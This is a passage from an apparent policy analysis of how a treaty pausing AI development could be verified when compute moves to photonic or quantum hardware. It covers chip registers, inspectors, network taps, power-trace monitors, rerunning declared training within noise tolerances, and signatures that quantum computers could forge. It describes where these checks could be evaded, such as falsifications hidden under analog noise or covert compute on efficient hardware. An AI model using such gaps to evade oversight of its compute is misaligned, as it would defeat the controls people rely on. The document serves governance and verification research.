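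Ordinary electronics has already reduced the power needed for a given amount of computing further than the hybrid case would. Jacobs reports that a Rubin draws about as much power as the T100 would, and the table's estimate is based on that. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Rubins would draw well under 3.85 megawatts, so the draft's estimate needs revising even if photonics fails. A limit in megawatts would better describe what satellites can find than a limit in H100s.

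### Signs that do not depend on power

Chip purchases leave traces even when the chips use little electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably could be too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so this gap in the records is a practical problem.

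No such register exists for photonic processors, but it would be easy to start one now because almost nobody owns these processors. Memory purchases would provide a second way to trace them. The 84 T100s would contain as much high-bandwidth memory as about 800 H100s, and a buyer without a declared site would have to explain that purchase.

Evidence can also come from people who know about a site. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing hardware vendors, data centre operators and the technicians who install cooling, and protecting whistleblowers. They rate whistleblowing as very useful for international verification at any size of cluster, which seems too optimistic for the smallest ones. If each person who knew about a secret site had a 5% chance of reporting it, a site with 100 such people would have a 99% chance of exposure, but a site with ten would have only a 40% chance. Efficient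 hardware needs fewer people as well as less power, which makes exposure less likely.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of a pause to fail as the amount of computing needed to be dangerous shrinks. If inspectors track all new chips, they only have to search for the old ones once, when the agreement begins. This is another reason to register photonic processors early, since inspectors would not have to find a registered machine by its heat.

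### How ready the methods for checking use are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify how AI chips are used: security features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could start with little preparation. The first three could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

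*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The first two columns below give some of its ratings. The taxonomy leaves out optical and quantum hardware, so the other two columns extend the comparison to them.

| Method | Readiness for electronic chips | Photonic processor with an electronic host | Quantum computer |
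|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Works, with trained inspectors | Works, with trained inspectors |
| Power measurement | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for recognising AI | Needs new reference recordings | Reveals little about the algorithm |
| External limits on networking | Near-term | Weaker if one machine can hold a whole model | Can limit ordinary data going in and out |
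| Replaying logged training | Needs research | Needs tolerances for noise | Only from the start, by comparing statistics |
| Secure reports from the chip | Near-term with commercial features, needs research for a treaty | Possible in the electronics | Possible in the control electronics |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Could count conversions | No meaningful FLOP count |

### Inspectors and cameras

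Inspection depends less on the type of hardware than other verification methods do. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. An inspector at a photonic site would compare serial numbers with the register, check which fibres connect which machines and look for processors in separate boxes.

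The draft requires a machine to stay switched off if nobody can verify what it is doing, and this rule works for any technology. A photonic processor is simple to disable because its optical array cannot multiply without a laser, which inspectors could seal or remove. A superconducting quantum computer has to stay near absolute zero, and cooling it again takes a day or more, so inspectors would have time to notice a restart. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about declared sites because someone can still cut the power to the building if every subtler method fails.

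Switching everything off also stops the AI services that a pause is supposed to allow. The remaining methods could let those services continue.

### Network measurements

A network tap records the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would compute a timestamped hash of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change. The operator would keep the data private. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to show that the declared work produces traffic with the same hashes.

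Tapping data links would work for a hybrid machine, because text, model weights and results travel to and from the optical processor as ordinary digital data. A quantum computer's instructions and measurement results are also ordinary digital data. Inspectors could not tap a quantum link in the same way, because measuring the photons would disturb the states they carry. But a trained model would have to leave the machine as ordinary data, and a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each would take up 200 gigabytes.

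New hardware could more easily undermine the draft's use of slow cables between groups of chips, which hampers training because the groups have to exchange gradients. A single T100 is supposed to have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough at 16 bytes per weight for a model with 48 billion parameters. If it could train such a model alone, it would have no gradients to send, and slow cables would have no effect. For machines with this much memory, inspectors would need to monitor the connection between the processor and its memory or host as well as the cables between machines. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest network taps already require redesigned hardware next to the chip, so photonics companies would have to plan for them early.

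### Power measurements

Power use can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. Kimpson trained a statistical model only on the declared work, which was idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it in five different ways. In a continuous test, the model caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

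The approach suits unfamiliar hardware because it needs no examples of forbidden work. Classifiers that learn to recognise training may not transfer. One published by other researchers labelled all of Kimpson's declared prompt processing as training. But the method depends heavily on honest reference recordings. In a rougher test, a monitor whose reference came from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. If the reference includes forbidden work, the monitor can miss training. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with real training.

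Photonic processors would make both steps harder. Their lasers and heaters draw power regardless of what the processor is calculating, and the heaters respond to room temperature, so a recording might go out of date sooner. But Jacobs reports that most of the T100's energy would go into conversion between light and electricity, which should vary with the work. Nobody seems to have tested this, and nobody could yet supply a realistic training run for the monitor to detect, because the networks trained on photonic chips so far are tiny. Even for electronic chips, Kimpson's result covers only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters.

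In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular pattern that training steps produce in a whole building's power use, using simulated data. A hybrid machine would probably still show some of this pattern, because its electronics have to update the weights after each step.

Inspectors could also use the meter to estimate the most hidden computing a site could be doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive an upper bound from the power trace and a few physical quantities. More efficient hardware loosens any such bound. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of a 10-megawatt site's power. The remaining 100 kilowatts could run about 140 H100s, or 50 to 100 T100s with a nominal capacity of 6,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents. A power meter therefore can't replace a count of the processors in the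 building.

### Rerunning declared work

An operator who declares a training run can save the weights at regular intervals and record which data came next. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random, repeat them on a computer they trust, and compare the resulting weights. They don't need to repeat much. If 5% of the intervals were false, checking 60 of them would expose at least one false interval with a probability of

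1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

Digital chips can reproduce a result exactly if the operator controls details such as the order of additions. An analog processor gives a slightly different answer each time. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a precision of 9.87 bits for products of 256 × 256 matrices, or about one part in 940. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

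*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a way to do this for low-precision digital hardware that should carry over to optics. Suppose a machine outputs C as the product of two matrices, A and B. The inspector chooses a random list of numbers, x, and calculates Cx, then multiplies B by x and A by the result. If C is right, the two answers agree except for rounding and noise. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes less than a thousandth of the work of multiplying A by B again.

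The inspector sets the tolerance by measuring the device's typical error on known problems and accepting up to three times that. In one test, the tolerance was 0.0006 and a corrupted result was off by 0.002, so the check rejected it. An analog processor with a typical error of 0.1% would get a tolerance of 0.3%, and any falsification smaller than that would pass a single check.

Repeating a computation helps inspectors tell random noise from a false result. In the lithium niobate experiment, the errors were spread evenly around zero, so averaging 100 repeats would make random noise ten times smaller but leave a false result equally wrong. Drift is harder to average out because it can push every result the same way. *Comparative Robustness of Mach-Zehender and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers* (2026) reports simulations in which accuracy depended jointly on laser noise, temperature drift,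 calibration and the network the processor ran. A single tolerance for all photonic chips would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. Inspectors should measure each device themselves, because an owner benefits from making it seem noisier than it is.

Small differences can also grow during training. If each step enlarged an existing difference by 5%, it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps, and an operator who honestly repeated a run would end with visibly different weights. Inspectors would therefore have to compare short stretches of training that start from the same saved weights. In a hybrid machine, those weights, the training data and the updates are all in the electronic host. Inspectors could rerun the host's part exactly and apply a tolerance only to the products computed optically.

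Inspectors could check inference by comparing the machine's answers with those of a digital replica. Microsoft's optical computer gave the same answer as its replica for 99.8% of pictures. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would produce about 20 mismatches, and rarely more than 35 by chance. If inspectors found 60, either the machine needed repair or it was not running the declared model.

Inspectors cannot compare snapshots saved partway through a quantum computation, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one destroys it. They can only rerun the declared program from the beginning and compare how often each result appears. Telling a frequency of 50% from one of 51% takes about 10,000 runs, and two programs whose results differ by less could remain indistinguishable.

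The instructions sent to a quantum computer are easier to check. They come from an ordinary computer, which can log every instruction, error-correction measurement and result. Inspectors can compare the log with the declared program and insert test problems with known answers. These logs are enough for now because no known quantum algorithm trains large models efficiently.

### Security features built into chips

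Many AI chips already contain parts of a reporting system. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and the chip starts only with approved firmware and can produce a signed report of its state. Ansari considers it feasible in the near term to use such features to check a chip's location. Several trusted servers would send the chip a challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove the chip is nearby. Setting up and running such a network for several years would cost less than a million dollars.

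Reports on a whole training run are much further off. The H100's protected mode does not cover work spread over many GPUs. Nvidia designed it to keep cloud customers' data apart, not to withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory. Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs to show when someone has tampered with it but need not resist every attack, because even a government would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one.

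On-chip counting of operations still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work began in January 2027, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A photonic chip able to break the draft's limits could exist by about 2030, so inspectors should plan to rely on external methods until the counters are widespread.

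An optical die has no transistors for security circuits, but the control chip beside it could hold them. One proposed design spreads 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each over a chip. The total of 400 million is less than 1% of the 50 billion transistors in Lightmatter's package. The control chip could also estimate the optical work by counting conversions, without measuring the light, because each list of inputs that enters a 128 × 128 array leads to 16,384 multiplications. A quantum computer's control electronics could also keep a signed log, but not a useful count of FLOP.

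### Quantum computers and digital signatures

All these reports depend on digital signatures. A chip signs its report with a private key that never leaves it, and inspectors check the signature with a matching public key. In some designs, a regulator instead signs a licence, and the chip stops working unless the signature is valid. Ansari describes designs that use ECDSA, a common type of signature that is secure only because ordinary computers cannot work out the private key from the public one.

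Someone with a large fault-tolerant quantum computer could forge the digital signatures on chips' reports or, in the licensing designs, on the regulator's approvals. The algorithm for this has existed since 1994, so only the machine is missing, whereas training a model on a quantum computer also requires an algorithm that nobody has found. The machine would be roughly the size needed to break RSA-2048 encryption, and the latest expert survey put the chance of that happening within ten years at 28–49%. Quantum computers could therefore weaken the monitoring of electronic chips long before they could train models themselves.

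Post-quantum signatures largely solve this problem for new hardware. They rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently, and the US standards agency NIST published the first two general-purpose standards for them in August 2024. The signatures are at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. At the smallest size, 10,000 chips reporting once a minute would still send only about 24 megabytes of signatures a minute. The circuits are also larger, so they could be harder to fit in security blocks of 40,000 transistors.

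Chips already in use are the harder case because, as Ansari notes, replacing cryptography built into hardware means replacing the hardware. AI chips normally last only a few years, so new ones would eventually solve the problem, but a pause that capped production would keep old chips running longer. Inspectors could put a sealed device between each old chip and the network to sign the reports with a post-quantum key. They would still have to check the device and the chip physically, because a valid signature proves which key signed a report, not that the report is true.
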